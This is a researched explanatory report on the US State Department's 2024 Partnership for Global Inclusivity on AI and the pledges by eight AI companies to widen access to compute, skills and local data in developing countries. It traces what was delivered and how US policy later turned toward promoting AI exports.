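# The Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI: what the State Department and eight companies promised developing countries, and what became of it

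## What was the partnership, and why was it created?

The Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI was a joint effort by the US State Department and eight technology companies to widen access to artificial intelligence in developing countries. Secretary of State Antony Blinken launched it on 23 September 2024 at Grand Central Station in New York, during the high-level week of the UN General Assembly. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. According to the department's launch fact sheet, *United States and Eight Companies Launch the Partnership for Global Inclusivity* (2024), the department and the companies together committed more than $100 million. They had three aims, which Blinken called the three Cs: compute (access to AI models and the computing power behind them), capacity (trained people) and context (local datasets).

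The partnership was a joint announcement of separate pledges, which the companies described in their own terms and over different periods. The only signed document that the U.S. Department of State mentioned was a memorandum of understanding with Google, a written statement of shared intentions, which covered $10 million of Google's money. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, told the audience that Meta was proud to "sign onto this new agreement". She may have meant that Meta had also signed something, or she may have been speaking loosely; neither the fact sheet nor the transcript of the event identifies a common text. The department named no secretariat, no pooled budget and no duty to report on progress. It also did not explain how it had arrived at the figure of $100 million, which Google's and Microsoft's pledges each exceed. No developing country's government was a member.

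### What developers and ministries lack

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, needed to train and run an AI model. Training is a large job that a developer does once or a few times. Running the model costs money every time a user asks it a question, so the bill grows with use. Few organisations anywhere own the machines; most rent them from a cloud company, and there are two common ways to reduce the cost. Compute credits are prepaid allowances that can be spent only on one company's cloud or AI services and usually expire. Application programming interface (API) access lets an organisation use a company's AI model from its own software. The company normally charges by the amount of use, but a company donating access waives the charge up to a limit.

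Poor countries are severely short of computing power. According to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), high-income countries had 77 per cent of the world's capacity in colocation data centres, which rent space to other firms, in June 2025, and low-income countries had less than 0.1 per cent. Countries can rent computing power over the internet instead of building data centres, but low-income countries buy virtually none of the cloud services that US firms export. Price is a large part of the reason. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) reported that many organisations in the poorer countries of Asia struggle to secure stable computing power because of its cost, and that in many of these countries only the government can afford a supercomputer.

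Staff are scarce as well. The World Bank found that low-income countries have less than 1 per cent of the world's computing specialists. Universities could train more, but industry outbids them for teachers, and 40 per cent of African universities in one survey had not updated their computing curricula in over five years. A health ministry that wants to adapt an AI model has to recruit from this small pool.

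The shortage of data is less obvious. A language model handles a language badly if it was trained on little text in that language. About 19 per cent of people speak English, but English accounts for 45 per cent of web addresses and 56 per cent of the open datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Most African languages have almost no data. *Not lost in translation* (African Business, 2026) describes a survey of language models that found support for 41 African languages. Only Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy were always supported, and over 98 per cent of the continent's languages had no support.

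The partnership's founders chose these three gaps. The World Bank uses a very similar list of four Cs. The additional one, connectivity, comes first and covers electricity, internet access and devices. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries are online, and a modest fixed broadband plan there costs 29 per cent of monthly income. Microsoft and Google included broadband, data centres and undersea cables among their pledges, but connectivity was not one of the partnership's shared aims. Two years later, nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa still lacked reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lacked dependable internet, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026).

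In the same release, Indermit Gill, the bank's chief economist, argued that developing countries can benefit from AI without large models or big data centres, by adapting small, cheap tools to local conditions. If Gill is right, credits and API access are sensible help, because they let people use and adjust existing models. Such help would do little for a country that wanted to build its own.

### What the three aims would add to one service

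At the launch, David Zapolsky of Amazon gave the example of Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan nonprofit. Its text-message service, PROMPTS, had by then reached 1.5 million pregnant women and new mothers. PROMPTS is older than the partnership, but it illustrates what each of the partnership's aims could contribute.

PROMPTS started in 2017. According to Alramamneh's *Technology in support of maternity*, Jacaranda's staff had meant to send one-way reminders but enabled replies by accident, and mothers began to text back with questions. At first a single agent answered up to 100 a day, according to AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, which has Jacaranda as a customer. In 2019, when the help desk could no longer keep up, Jacaranda added software that sorted messages by urgency and sent prewritten replies. Context's *Lack of African language AI tools deepens digital divide* reports that Jacaranda then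 developed a Swahili language model, UlizaLlama, by adapting Llama 3, which Meta lets others download and modify.

PROMPTS receives 10,000 to 12,000 questions a day, and each one the model handles uses computing time. Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health* puts the total cost of the service at about $2.50 per mother, of which Kenyan counties pay a tenth and philanthropy the rest. Jacaranda aimed to reduce this to $1.50 in 2026 through cheaper compute, messaging and enrolment. Compute credits would therefore reduce only one of several costs, and only until they ran out. They are better suited to a one-off training job. The start-up Lelapa AI got the computing time to train InkubaLM, a model for five African languages, as a credit through Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, ITWeb reported.

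API access would have spared Jacaranda the work of running its own model. But Jacaranda would have had to pay for each question after using up the free allowance, and mothers' health details would have passed through a foreign company's servers, which the World Bank lists among the risks of depending on foreign AI providers. With an open model, Jacaranda could also change supplier. MIT Solve, a programme that backs social ventures, describes a version of PROMPTS that runs on Gemma, Google's family of open models, and handles more than 15,000 questions a day.

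Capacity here means engineers who can adapt a model and people who can catch its mistakes. Jacaranda estimated that the program still made errors in 30 per cent of cases, Alramamneh reports, while AWS advertises that the model can answer 70 per cent of questions; the two figures may well be the same measurement. When the software detects a danger sign, as it does in about 7 per cent of messages, one of 13 staff members, including nurses and nutritionists, telephones the mother. *Demo*, a paper on maternal health models for languages with little data, presents an automated auditor that the engineers built to keep checking the quality of the model's replies. A free introductory course in AI does not teach anyone to build such an auditor, though an engineer who later builds one might start there.

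Jacaranda had to create its own context. African countries have no common health information system, and the records that exist are often late or inconsistent, so there was no ready collection of Swahili health conversations to train on. Jacaranda used its own database of more than a million health questions and answers. To match it, another organisation starting from nothing would need years of messages or an open dataset that someone else had paid for. The partnership's third aim offered such open datasets.

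Alramamneh cites a study of over 700 Kenyan women in which mothers enrolled in PROMPTS were twice as likely to make postnatal visits as mothers who were not. But the programme operates in only 23 of Kenya's 47 counties and is missing from the semi-arid north, where access to care is worst. Much of the population there is nomadic and hard to enrol, and there are too few clinics for referrals, problems that compute, training and data would not solve.

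### Blinken's argument

In his speech *Secretary Antony J. Blinken at the Advancing Sustainable Development*, Blinken (2024) said the AI revolution was leaving people behind because they lacked access or capacity. He argued that this harmed Americans too. Rising temperatures and deadly viruses cross borders, and food shortages can lead to conflict and mass migration, so the United States needs partners everywhere who have the tools to work on such problems. Blinken therefore described inclusion as "not an act of generosity" but a way to serve the national interest and the interests of American firms, entrepreneurs and investors.

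Blinken also argued that no country has a monopoly on good ideas, and that for nearly every problem, someone somewhere has at least the beginnings of an answer. He said giving more people the means to adapt AI would make a world-changing application more likely.

The two arguments support slightly different programmes. If the goal is for good ideas to emerge anywhere, it matters little whose cloud or model people use, and open tools would serve best. American firms, however, have an interest in people using their own platforms. Blinken did not explain how they would gain, but the likely way is that a developer who learns on one company's platform, with credits that only that company accepts, may stay on as a paying customer. Blinken promised both kinds of help, mentioning "more open-source tools" in the same sentence as compute credits.

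The company speakers mostly took up the first theme. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that Thomas Edison's first power plant had opened in lower Manhattan 142 years earlier and that 43 per cent of people in Africa still had no electricity. He said AI should take a decade to reach everyone, not another century and a half. James Manyika of Google warned against letting the digital divide become an AI divide. Sarah Heck of Anthropic invited governments in developing countries to come forward, even "a team of two people sitting in Uganda".

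### Where it stood in the Biden administration's diplomacy

Blinken described governance, meaning international rules and norms for safe AI, as the foundation of inclusion. The partnership followed a year of work on such rules. At the UN General Assembly in September 2023, the US government announced $15 million in foreign assistance to help countries develop and govern AI. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus its first resolution on AI, which the United States had drafted. In July the State Department published a guide to managing the human rights risks of AI. In early September, a few weeks before the partnership's launch, the United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A network of government AI safety institutes was already planned as the next step. The Commerce and State Departments hosted its first meeting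 in San Francisco that November, where members presented the results of a first joint testing exercise and announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content.

Most of this concerned rules and risks. The partnership was the part that offered developing countries something to use, and the administration attached public money to it. Blinken said the State Department and USAID, the government's aid agency, would spend $33 million on AI in development: $10 million for access and $23 million for governance, human rights, exchanges and related programmes. In the fact sheet, however, the State Department only "intends" to provide the $10 million, if funds are available, and "plans" to provide the rest, working with Congress.

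### The Research Agenda and the Playbook

Blinken also released two documents that day, both of which originated in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The Global AI Research Agenda is for people who fund and carry out research. According to Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Workers in the US Global AI Research Agenda*, USAID and the State Department drew it up with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, and invited public comment in March 2024. The agenda recommends principles, priorities and practices for AI research across borders, including research on how AI affects people and labour markets. It aims for a "holistic and coordinated approach" that benefits everyone, a phrase quoted in AIhub's *US Global AI Research Agenda report released* (2024). The agenda relates only indirectly to the three aims, because it covers how to do research rather than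 how to provide access, though joint research projects can train scientists and produce data.

USAID's *AI in Global Development Playbook* (2024) is the more practical of the two, 46 pages for aid workers, policymakers, foundations and companies active in low- and middle-income countries. Its authors consulted hundreds of officials, organisations and firms, and they illustrate their advice with case studies. The executive summary, which ICTworks' *Introducing the United States AI in Global Development Playbook* (2024) reproduces, groups the recommendations into eight areas, and three of them match the partnership's aims closely:

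- For compute, USAID recommends making computing and data storage cheaper and easier to get, through API access and trusted cloud services among other means.
- For capacity, it recommends teaching AI skills at all levels and in all sectors. The same recommendation covers safety nets for workers whose jobs AI changes, and a say for workers and unions, neither of which appears among the partnership's aims.
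- For context, it recommends building datasets that reflect local languages, cultures and conditions, so that models work better where people use them.

The other five areas are digital infrastructure and energy, evidence of what works, good governance, openness and transparency, and climate. Digital infrastructure includes connectivity, which the partnership's three Cs leave out. On evidence, USAID's summary calls for rigorous testing of AI in development settings and broad publication of the findings, so that donors can tell which projects deserve more money. The department and the companies announced no such testing or publication for the partnership itself.

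## What did each party promise, and what has it delivered?

The pledges ranged from $1 million to more than $12 billion. Most were in kind, consisting of credits, training or expertise that the company values at a price it sets itself. Giving away $1 million of credits at list price normally costs a company less than $1 million, because the price includes its profit margin, and credits that nobody uses cost it almost nothing.

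The amounts in the table come from the U.S. Department of State's fact sheet. "Not assessed" in the last column means the company may or may not have kept its promise.

| Party | Promise | Form | Aim | Made for the partnership? | Known delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | $10 million for access; $23 million for other AI programmes | Foreign assistance and exchange funding, if available | Compute; some capacity | The $10 million, yes; the rest alongside it | A call for applicants in January 2025 |
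| Amazon (AWS) | $10 million in credits; AI training for two million more people by 2025 | Credits; training | Compute; capacity | Credits yes; training no | Not assessed |
| Anthropic | Up to $1 million in access to its Claude models for government projects | API access and subscriptions | Compute | Yes | Not assessed |
| Google | $120 million training fund; $10 million of its wider giving under the memorandum | Grants and training | Capacity; the memorandum's share unspecified | Fund announced days earlier; memorandum yes | Training under a regional fund of the same name; no account found of the $10 million |
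| IBM | Up to $45 million by the end of 2028; AI training for two million people by 2026 | Expertise, technology and training | Mainly capacity | No, existing programmes | Not assessed |
| Meta | More than $10 million in 2024 and 2025 | Grants, training and advertising credits | Capacity; access to open models | Unclear | Not assessed |
| Microsoft | More than $12 billion in 2024 and 2025 | Mostly commercial investment | Compute; capacity; also connectivity | Unclear | A planned Kenyan data centre not begun by January 2026; the rest not assessed |
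| Nvidia | $10 million a year | Training | Capacity | Yes | Not assessed |
| OpenAI | An initial $1 million in credits, with training, through a new OpenAI Academy | API credits; training | Compute; capacity | Yes | Academy running with a wider audience; total credits given out unknown |

### Adding up the pledges

Since the department did not itemise its total, the sums below are a reconstruction from the fact sheet and have no official standing.

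The six company pledges most closely tied to the partnership total about $42 million: $10 million each from AWS, Google (under the memorandum), Meta and Nvidia (for one year of training), and $1 million each from Anthropic and OpenAI. The government's $33 million brings the total to $75 million, and IBM's $45 million brings it to $120 million. Microsoft's investment raises it to more than $12 billion, and the other pledges hardly change that figure.

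The total could also pass $100 million in other ways. Counting four years of Nvidia's training instead of one would raise the $75 million to $105 million. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, counted Google's $120 million training fund and put the companies' commitments in the hundreds of millions. The official wording was also inconsistent. In the fact sheet the parties "commit" the money, but in the January 2025 call for applicants, circulated by Turkey's Council of Higher Education (YÖK), they had only "announced plans to provide" it.

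It is unclear whether Nvidia promised $10 million once or every year. Ned Finkle, the company's vice president of government affairs, promised $10 million a year at the launch, and the fact sheet gives the same figure. But *NVIDIA Partners for Globally Inclusive AI in US Government Initiative*, Nvidia's own announcement, put the training at about $10 million and did not describe the sum as annual. If it was a single sum, the two versions differ by $40 million over five years. The announcement also named Apple as a partner, which the department did not, so it may have followed an earlier draft. Neither version gives an end date.

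The government's share was conditional, and much of it had little to do with the three aims. Of the $23 million, the department planned to spend:

- over $12 million on using AI to advance democracy, human and labour rights, and justice;
- about $5 million on educational and cultural exchanges that build AI skills;
- over $3 million on detecting disinformation and keeping online hate against religious minorities from turning into violence;
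- $1.3 million on USAID's responsible AI work;
- $1.2 million on an AI policy framework for members of the Organization of American States.

Only the exchanges clearly count as capacity building. Together with the $10 million for access, they bring the government money that clearly served the partnership's aims to about $15 million.

### How much was for compute, and how much for data

Only AWS, Anthropic and OpenAI offered the partnership a stated dollar value of credits or model access, and their offers total $12 million. Two larger figures came up at the launch, but neither should be counted in full.

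Brad Smith said Microsoft would give more than 30,000 nonprofits in the Global South over $500 million of free access to "digital technology and compute". That is roughly $17,000 per nonprofit. Smith did not say how much was for AI, and the phrase could cover ordinary office software. The State Department's fact sheet mentions Microsoft's help to nonprofits but gives no dollar value for it.

Nvidia said its existing start-up programme, Inception, had already arranged more than $60 million in cloud credits for start-ups in emerging economies during 2024. Nvidia's cloud partners provided the credits. Finkle remarked that many of those partners were in the room, so some of the credits may have come from the other companies in the partnership.

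Local datasets had almost no dedicated funding. No company committed a specific amount to them, although several mentioned relevant work. Meta announced a project with UNESCO and Hugging Face to offer translation in 200 languages, using a model Meta had already built. It also pointed to more than 200 datasets it had already published, including maps of population and poverty. IBM cited its work with NASA and the UN Development Programme on data about the earth and access to energy.

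OpenAI contributed professional translations of the Massive Multitask Language Understanding benchmark, a well-known test of AI models. It had paid for versions in 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba (OpenAI, 2024). Developers can use the translated test to measure how well a model handles Yoruba, but they still need Yoruba text to train one.

### Which pledges were new

Nobody can know for certain what the companies would have done without the partnership, but the wording of the pledges gives a rough indication. AWS gave its credits "in support of this partnership", Nvidia offered its training "under this partnership", and Anthropic used a similar phrase. Google signed its memorandum for the occasion, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the Academy from the stage. These five pledges total about $32 million.

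Google's larger sums have a weaker connection to the partnership. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had announced the $120 million fund at a UN summit the weekend before the launch. Bhatia (2024), in *Google at the 79th United Nations General Assembly*, described the fund on the day of the launch without mentioning the partnership or the memorandum. The fact sheet also lists another $275 million, which Bhatia described as "already committed".

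IBM told the department that it had extended an existing pledge. Meta's and Microsoft's promises covered all of 2024 and 2025, and almost nine months of that period had passed by the launch, so some of the spending must have been planned or made before Blinken announced the partnership. Microsoft also expects to earn money from its data centres by renting out computing power.

Some of these pledges would be hard to judge even with a complete record of delivery. AWS and IBM each promised to train two million people, but anywhere in the world, so they could meet their targets mostly in rich countries. AWS had already trained more than 31 million people in cloud skills before the launch. Microsoft did confine its target of five million people to the Global South. Anthropic promised "up to" $1 million, which it could honour even if governments used very little, so the useful figure would be how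 much access they used. Meta's money was for work around the world with its Llama models, and part of it was advertising credit, which does not pay for computing.

### Google's training funds

Google has several programmes called the AI Opportunity Fund, and it is unclear which of them count towards the $120 million. The $75 million American fund is older than the partnership. *Google just dropped millions of dollars to teach more people* (Thier, 2024) reported it in April 2024. Google also has a €15 million fund for Europe. If the global figure includes either fund, a good part of the money was not meant for developing countries.

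The Asia-Pacific fund comes closest to the partnership's purpose, and its results are the easiest to follow. AVPN, a network of social investors, chooses the organisations that receive the money. *Preparing Asia Pacific's workforce for the AI future* (Gupta, 2025) introduced 49 of them and announced another $12 million. A further $10 million for educators brought the total to $37 million in 2026, according to Google's *Putting educators at the center of AI learning*. The fund had trained more than 500,000 workers and 11,000 small businesses since 2024. It supports training in India, Indonesia and the Philippines, but also in Singapore and South Korea, which are rich countries.

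Google had committed $27 million before the last addition. That is at most about $54 for each of the 500,000 workers, which suggests short courses. Google quoted teachers who found the training useful but gave no figures on how participants used it afterwards. It now aims to reach 4.7 million learners and educators in 19 countries.

Google has also committed $37 million to AI in Africa, according to ritu (2025) on the aid-news site fundsforNGOs. The sum happens to match the Asia-Pacific total, and the article does not connect it with the partnership. The $10 million under the memorandum would be the clearest test of what the partnership added to Google's giving, but no public account of how it was used has been found.

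### OpenAI Academy

OpenAI created the Academy for the launch and then changed its purpose. It was originally meant to support developers and organisations working on local problems, starting in low- and middle-income countries. Besides the $1 million in credits, OpenAI promised technical guidance, a global network of developers, and contests and incubators run with philanthropists.

Six months later OpenAI (2025) opened a free online hub for anyone wanting to learn about AI, including teachers, students, job-seekers and small business owners. The partner institutions it named were American, among them Georgia Tech, Miami Dade College and Goodwill, and it was planning partnerships in the Asia-Pacific region and Latin America. OpenAI's *Expanding economic opportunity with AI* later set a target of certifying 10 million Americans by 2030. It also said the company had launched the Academy "earlier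 this year", which fits the online hub but not the programme Altman had announced beside Blinken.

The Academy grew quickly in this form. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years, Launches Community Trainer Program* (2026) gives OpenAI's totals as more than 250 events and over 4 million people engaging with its content. One of the largest programmes brought together more than 1,600 teachers and school leaders in eight American cities. The totals are not broken down by country, and "engaging" could mean anything from finishing a course to opening a page once. In October 2026 OpenAI was offering courses for office workers, software builders, managers and educators. A developer in Kampala could use the course for software builders, but the Academy no longer gave priority to developers in developing countries.

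The credits are harder to trace, and the best evidence is from India. In June 2025 OpenAI gave a new round of credits to 11 Indian nonprofits (Aryan, 2025, *OpenAI to provide fresh API credits to 11 Indian non-profit organisations*). One of them, Rocket Learning, uses WhatsApp and AI to help parents and daycare workers teach small children, and another, Noora Health, sends medical guidance to patients' families. Both are the kind of organisation Altman had talked about.

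According to IANS's *OpenAI expands its global AI for impact programme in India*, the new round brought the programme's grants to $150,000. But the accelerator that gave them had already supported Indian nonprofits for a year and only later became part of the Academy. Rediff's *OpenAI Academy India* reported that OpenAI also promised up to $100,000 in credits to 50 fellows or start-ups approved by the Indian government's AI programme, or about $2,000 each if they share that sum. Together the two commitments come to at most $250,000, a quarter of the original pledge, and neither report identifies them as part of it. None of these accounts gives a total for the credits OpenAI has handed out.

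The Academy reached Africa in October 2025 with a free two-day event at the University of Lagos for about 120 people, some of them online. According to the university's *Scripting Africa's AI Future*, the idea began when Babatunde Sawyerr, a computer scientist there, wrote a LinkedIn post about a machine-learning workshop that caught the attention of Emmanuel Lubanzadio, OpenAI's Africa lead. Three facilitators taught machine learning, ethics and practical tools, and Lubanzadio demonstrated ChatGPT.

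On the first day of the event, Sawyerr and Lubanzadio also launched ChatGPT Go, a subscription that cost 7,000 naira a month in Nigeria, where the cheapest plan had been 31,500. The lower price widens access for individuals, but they still have to pay. The university's account does not mention API credits or the partnership. If participants received only two days of teaching, they got much less than the support for developers that OpenAI had announced in New York.

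A second African site was under discussion by June 2026. *Kenya in Talks With OpenAI to Bring First OpenAI Academy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported President William Ruto's statement that Nairobi might host the first one in Eastern Africa. OpenAI and the Gates Foundation have also announced a much larger commitment, a $50 million project to bring AI into healthcare in Rwanda, according to Pan African Review's *Corporate Interests Must Not Co-Opt Africa's AI Moment*. That project is separate from the 2024 pledge and does not count towards it. The same article argues that there is "scant evidence" of lasting social or economic benefit to participants from technology companies' many training schemes and research centres in Africa. The Academy's attendance figures are not evidence against that criticism, because they do not show what people did with the training.

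### Microsoft's data centres and the Kenyan project

Microsoft's $12 billion promise is difficult to check because the company and the department described it differently. On stage, Smith said the money would build AI data centres in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa. The department's fact sheet listed connectivity and training as well. Neither version broke the sum down by country or purpose, so spending on a data centre in Malaysia and on broadband in rural Africa could both count.

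Microsoft planned to invest $1 billion in a data centre in Kenya and to have it running by May 2026. Construction had not begun by January of that year, according to *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building* (Okolo, 2026), which cites the news outlet Semafor. Semafor's explanation was that government contracts alone do not justify an investment of that size for a listed company such as Microsoft.

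The department's fact sheet did not name the Kenyan project, and Microsoft may have met its $12 billion target elsewhere. But the pledge's two-year period had ended by the time Okolo wrote, and the project had not produced a new data centre in Kenya. A start-up in Nairobi could still rent Microsoft's computing power from abroad, as it could before the partnership.

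## What happened to the government's part after January 2025?

The State Department had invited project ideas, but a new president paused foreign aid before the call closed. No project selected by the department is publicly known, nor is any decision to end the partnership. The department has since resumed funding AI abroad, but mainly to help other countries buy American technology.

### The call of January 2025

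The call was a one-page flyer, the U.S. Department of State's *Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI*, attached to a diplomatic cable. The cable probably went out in the first days of January 2025, since its serial number is low. The flyer listed the three aims and set a deadline of 31 January for expressions of interest, which are usually short outlines that come before a full application. Turkey's Council of Higher Education (YÖK) passed the call on in a notice dated 17 January. YÖK (2025) said the department planned to allocate $10 million, the sum Blinken had announced for access to AI.

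The terms described in *Apply Now* (Vota, 2025), a post on the aid-technology site ICTworks, suggested that a proposal should be a State Department project with at least one leader affiliated with government. The project should also need seats on Claude Pro (a paid subscription to Anthropic's assistant), credits for Anthropic's API, or credits for using Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. A nonprofit without an official partner would apparently not have qualified.

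Vota thought the call "probably" concerned Anthropic's pledge. That is a reasonable guess, since the call offered only ways to use Claude and Anthropic had reserved its pledge for government projects. But YÖK linked the call to the department's own $10 million. Both may be right, because the department could have combined donated access with aid money for other costs.

Donald Trump took office on 20 January and ordered a 90-day pause in new foreign development aid the same day. The deadline for expressions of interest fell eleven days later. The $10 million was foreign assistance, which an agency must commit to a project before spending it. The companies' credits did not depend on Congress, so the pause did not stop Anthropic or Amazon from giving them. But the applicants had written to the department, whose staff still had to choose among them.

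News reports and web searches show no selected project or award. The department may still have made an award. It could have passed credits to an embassy's project without announcing it, and USAspending, the federal spending database, may list an award under another title.

### What was left of the partnership

The administration then closed or cut the offices that would have done the work. USAID, which had been due to receive a small share of the government's money, stopped running aid programmes on 1 July 2025. Later that month the State Department dismissed diplomats and experts from its Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy. The department had created the bureau in 2022 to lead its digital diplomacy, and the bureau runs much of its digital aid. The partnership's launch fact sheet listed an address at the bureau as its press contact. According to Okolo, the dismissals effectively split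 the bureau apart, but it kept its name and went on publishing calls for new programmes.

Okolo's January 2026 article, the fullest outside assessment of the partnership's status, calls that status "unclear" in one passage but calls the partnership "inoperational" in another. "Unclear" fits the evidence better, because Okolo cites no termination and none has come to light since. The partnership may have ended without a formal decision, since it had no secretariat or common budget to close.

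Okolo also says that the kinds of programme covered by the department's other $23 million, such as human rights work, exchanges and policy frameworks, face "uncertain prospects". AI Connect, an older State Department programme run with the Atlantic Council, a think tank, had held no events since November 2024. But a science and technology programme with Southeast Asian countries was still active and due to run until 2027.

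Two web pages could mislead anyone checking whether the partnership still exists. The launch fact sheet now has a banner marking it as archived and no longer updated, but the same banner appears on everything the department released online under Biden and does not show that this partnership ended. The grant-search site Granted AI has a page based on the fact sheet, *Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI (PGIAI)*, which lists the partnership as a funding opportunity with "rolling deadlines". The site appears to have generated that entry automatically from the 2024 text, so it is not evidence of an open call.

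The two documents Blinken released at the launch lost their official backing. Trump revoked the executive order behind them on his first day in office. Okolo describes the Global AI Research Agenda as "non-operational", which presumably means that nobody in government is coordinating or funding research under it, since the agenda consisted of recommendations. The AI in Global Development Playbook lost its publisher when USAID closed. Aid workers can still follow its advice, but USAID can no longer update it or pay for the rigorous testing it recommends.

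Claude is the only product that applicants are known to have been offered. On 27 February 2026, Trump directed federal agencies to take steps to drop tools from its maker, Anthropic, and the State Department moved its internal chatbot from Claude to an OpenAI model, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). It is unclear whether the directive affected donated access for projects abroad. The directive seems not to have lasted, since GSA, the government's purchasing agency, now lists Claude for all federal agencies at a discount.

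### Three funding notices from the same bureau

The cyberspace bureau's funding notices are the best guide to how its priorities changed. In a funding notice, a US agency publicly invites organisations to compete for money and sets out the purpose, the budget and which results the winner must report.

Three of the bureau's notices are relevant, though none was a call for the partnership itself. The U.S. Department of State's *Building Capacity for Responsible, Inclusive, and Rights-Respecting Approaches to AI* (2024) closed about six weeks before the partnership's launch. The other two are the department's *Technology Gateway Program (TECHGATE)* (2025) and *Fueling AI Innovation and Adoption (FAIIA)* (2026).

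| | Rights-respecting AI (2024) | TECHGATE (2025) | FAIIA (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Visible US leadership on AI at the UN; support abroad for safe and trustworthy AI | Foreign governments buying and using American and other trusted technology | Partner countries that are ready for AI and will buy it from American firms |
| Budget over three years | $3 million | Up to $25 million | $4 million |
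| Source of money | Fiscal 2023 fund to counter Chinese influence | Fiscal 2024 aid, $12 million of it for Europe, Eurasia and Central Asia | Fiscal 2024 aid |
| Who could apply | American and foreign nonprofits, companies, international organisations | US-based organisations | US-based organisations |
| Help for recipients | Workshops, exchanges, policy advice | Equipment, software and AI tools, with installation and training | National AI strategies, regulatory advice, training, cloud credits |
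| Measures of success | People trained, policies written, advocacy by civil society | Deals signed and their value, private investment, organisations reached | Deals signed, people trained, policies written |
| Winner | Meridian International Center | Cadmus | None announced |

The 2024 project was about governance and would not have given a developer in Nairobi any computing power. The winner was to train officials and civil society groups from 12 to 24 countries, often alongside UN meetings, and to help governments write AI policies that respected human rights. The project was also meant to serve American interests. The bureau wanted to count the civil society groups whose advocacy at the UN was "aligned with U.S. policy preferences". Meridian, a Washington nonprofit, says on an undated page of the same title that it is running the project with the Atlantic Council. It is unclear whether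 the work continued after the aid pause.

TECHGATE is a purchasing service for foreign governments. A government asks for help, and the bureau decides whether the request suits US policy. A contractor then examines what the government lacks, whether the proposed solution would work there and whether the government could afford to keep it running. Once the bureau approves the proposal, the contractor buys the equipment or software, installs it, trains the staff and draws up a plan for the government to take over the costs. The contractor cannot normally sell its own products through the programme.

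The catalogue includes laptops, firewalls and satellite equipment, as well as an AI category that covers specialised computing hardware, models, applications, and systems for preparing and labelling data. With this category and the compulsory training, TECHGATE could serve all three of the partnership's aims. It is open mainly to government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, so a nonprofit such as Jacaranda Health would need its government to apply or the bureau to make an exception.

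The bureau posted the TECHGATE notice on 11 July 2025, according to HigherGov's *TECHGATE* (2025), and expected to choose a winner that September. In February 2026 the consulting firm Cadmus (2026) announced that it had won, without giving the amount or naming a first recipient. Cadmus called the programme a platform for "commercial diplomacy" and said it would help American firms enter foreign markets. There is no known account of equipment delivered under TECHGATE.

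FAIIA is closer to the partnership in content. The bureau wants to train officials to run AI systems themselves, give them cloud credits and software licences to practise with, and set up centres where they can use computing power and datasets. It expects governments to rely less on outside consultants as a result. All of this would have fitted under compute, capacity and context. But the bureau justifies the help differently, saying it would produce partners who will "ultimately purchase and integrate American AI technologies". It also suggests introducing the newly trained officials to American companies with products to sell.

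FAIIA's $4 million budget has to cover three years and several countries. Applicants who know Southeast Asia and the Pacific islands may get preference. The official listing for *Fueling AI Innovation and Adoption* (2026) gives 11 May as the closing date, and the bureau had hoped to start work that month. No award has become public since.

### What changed and what stayed the same

All three notices involve competition with China. In 2024 it showed mainly in the funding source, while the text was about human rights and the UN. In 2025 and 2026 it became part of the stated purpose. The TECHGATE notice says China uses subsidies to undercut other suppliers, and the FAIIA notice proposes training that would limit the spread of Chinese models and standards.

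The bureau's attitude to regulation changed more. In 2024 it wanted to help governments write rules that managed the risks of AI and protected rights. In 2026 it wanted to push back against "excessive and onerous regulation", although privacy and algorithmic transparency were still on its list of subjects for new policies. It kept several of its measures of success, with the same numbers. Indicator 2.2, for instance, still counts the policies, laws or regulations that governments draft or adopt with American help, whether they add or remove protections against harmful uses of AI.

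The main new measure is the number of deals, along with their value and how many involve an American company. It comes first in FAIIA's list, ahead of the number of people trained, and the counts of civil society advocacy are gone. TECHGATE's standard measures leave out the number of people trained, even though the contractor has to train people. These choices matter because contractors tend to concentrate on what they must report. A ministry that learned to adapt a free model and bought nothing would meet the partnership's aims without adding to the count of deals.

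Both later programmes use money that Congress appropriated for fiscal 2024, the budget year that ended a week after the partnership's launch. The bureau may have moved the partnership's $10 million into them, but no document shows that it did. The State Department did not say at the launch which year's money it would use, and the main account behind both programmes, Economic Support Funds, pays for many kinds of aid. The timing does show that the bureau still had aid money to spend on technology abroad after January 2025. TECHGATE and FAIIA have a combined ceiling of $29 million, nearly three times the department's offer for the partnership, though TECHGATE's share covers much more than AI.

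### From aid to exports

FAIIA is meant to prepare customers for a larger scheme, the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created in July 2025 through Executive Order 14320. The order concerns the "American AI technology stack", meaning the chips, data centres, models and applications that make up a working AI service. American companies form a consortium and propose a package to the US Department of Commerce, which decides whether to designate it as being in the national interest. US officials then offer foreign buyers a "menu" of the approved packages. The department also plans a second kind of consortium, formed in response to a particular deal.

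In February 2026 the administration added ways to help buyers use and pay for these packages. At a summit in India, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios announced a US Tech Corps, a National Champions Initiative and new financing that included a World Bank fund, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports, Standards, Financing to New Global Strategies*. The State Department also began piloting an AI export "concierge" for selected allies, according to Edwards (2026) in *State Department Launches AI Export ‘Concierge’ Pilot for Pax Silica Partners*.

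Those allies belong to Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that want to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other things AI depends on. In June 2026 the United States announced further initiatives to expand the group, according to *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026).

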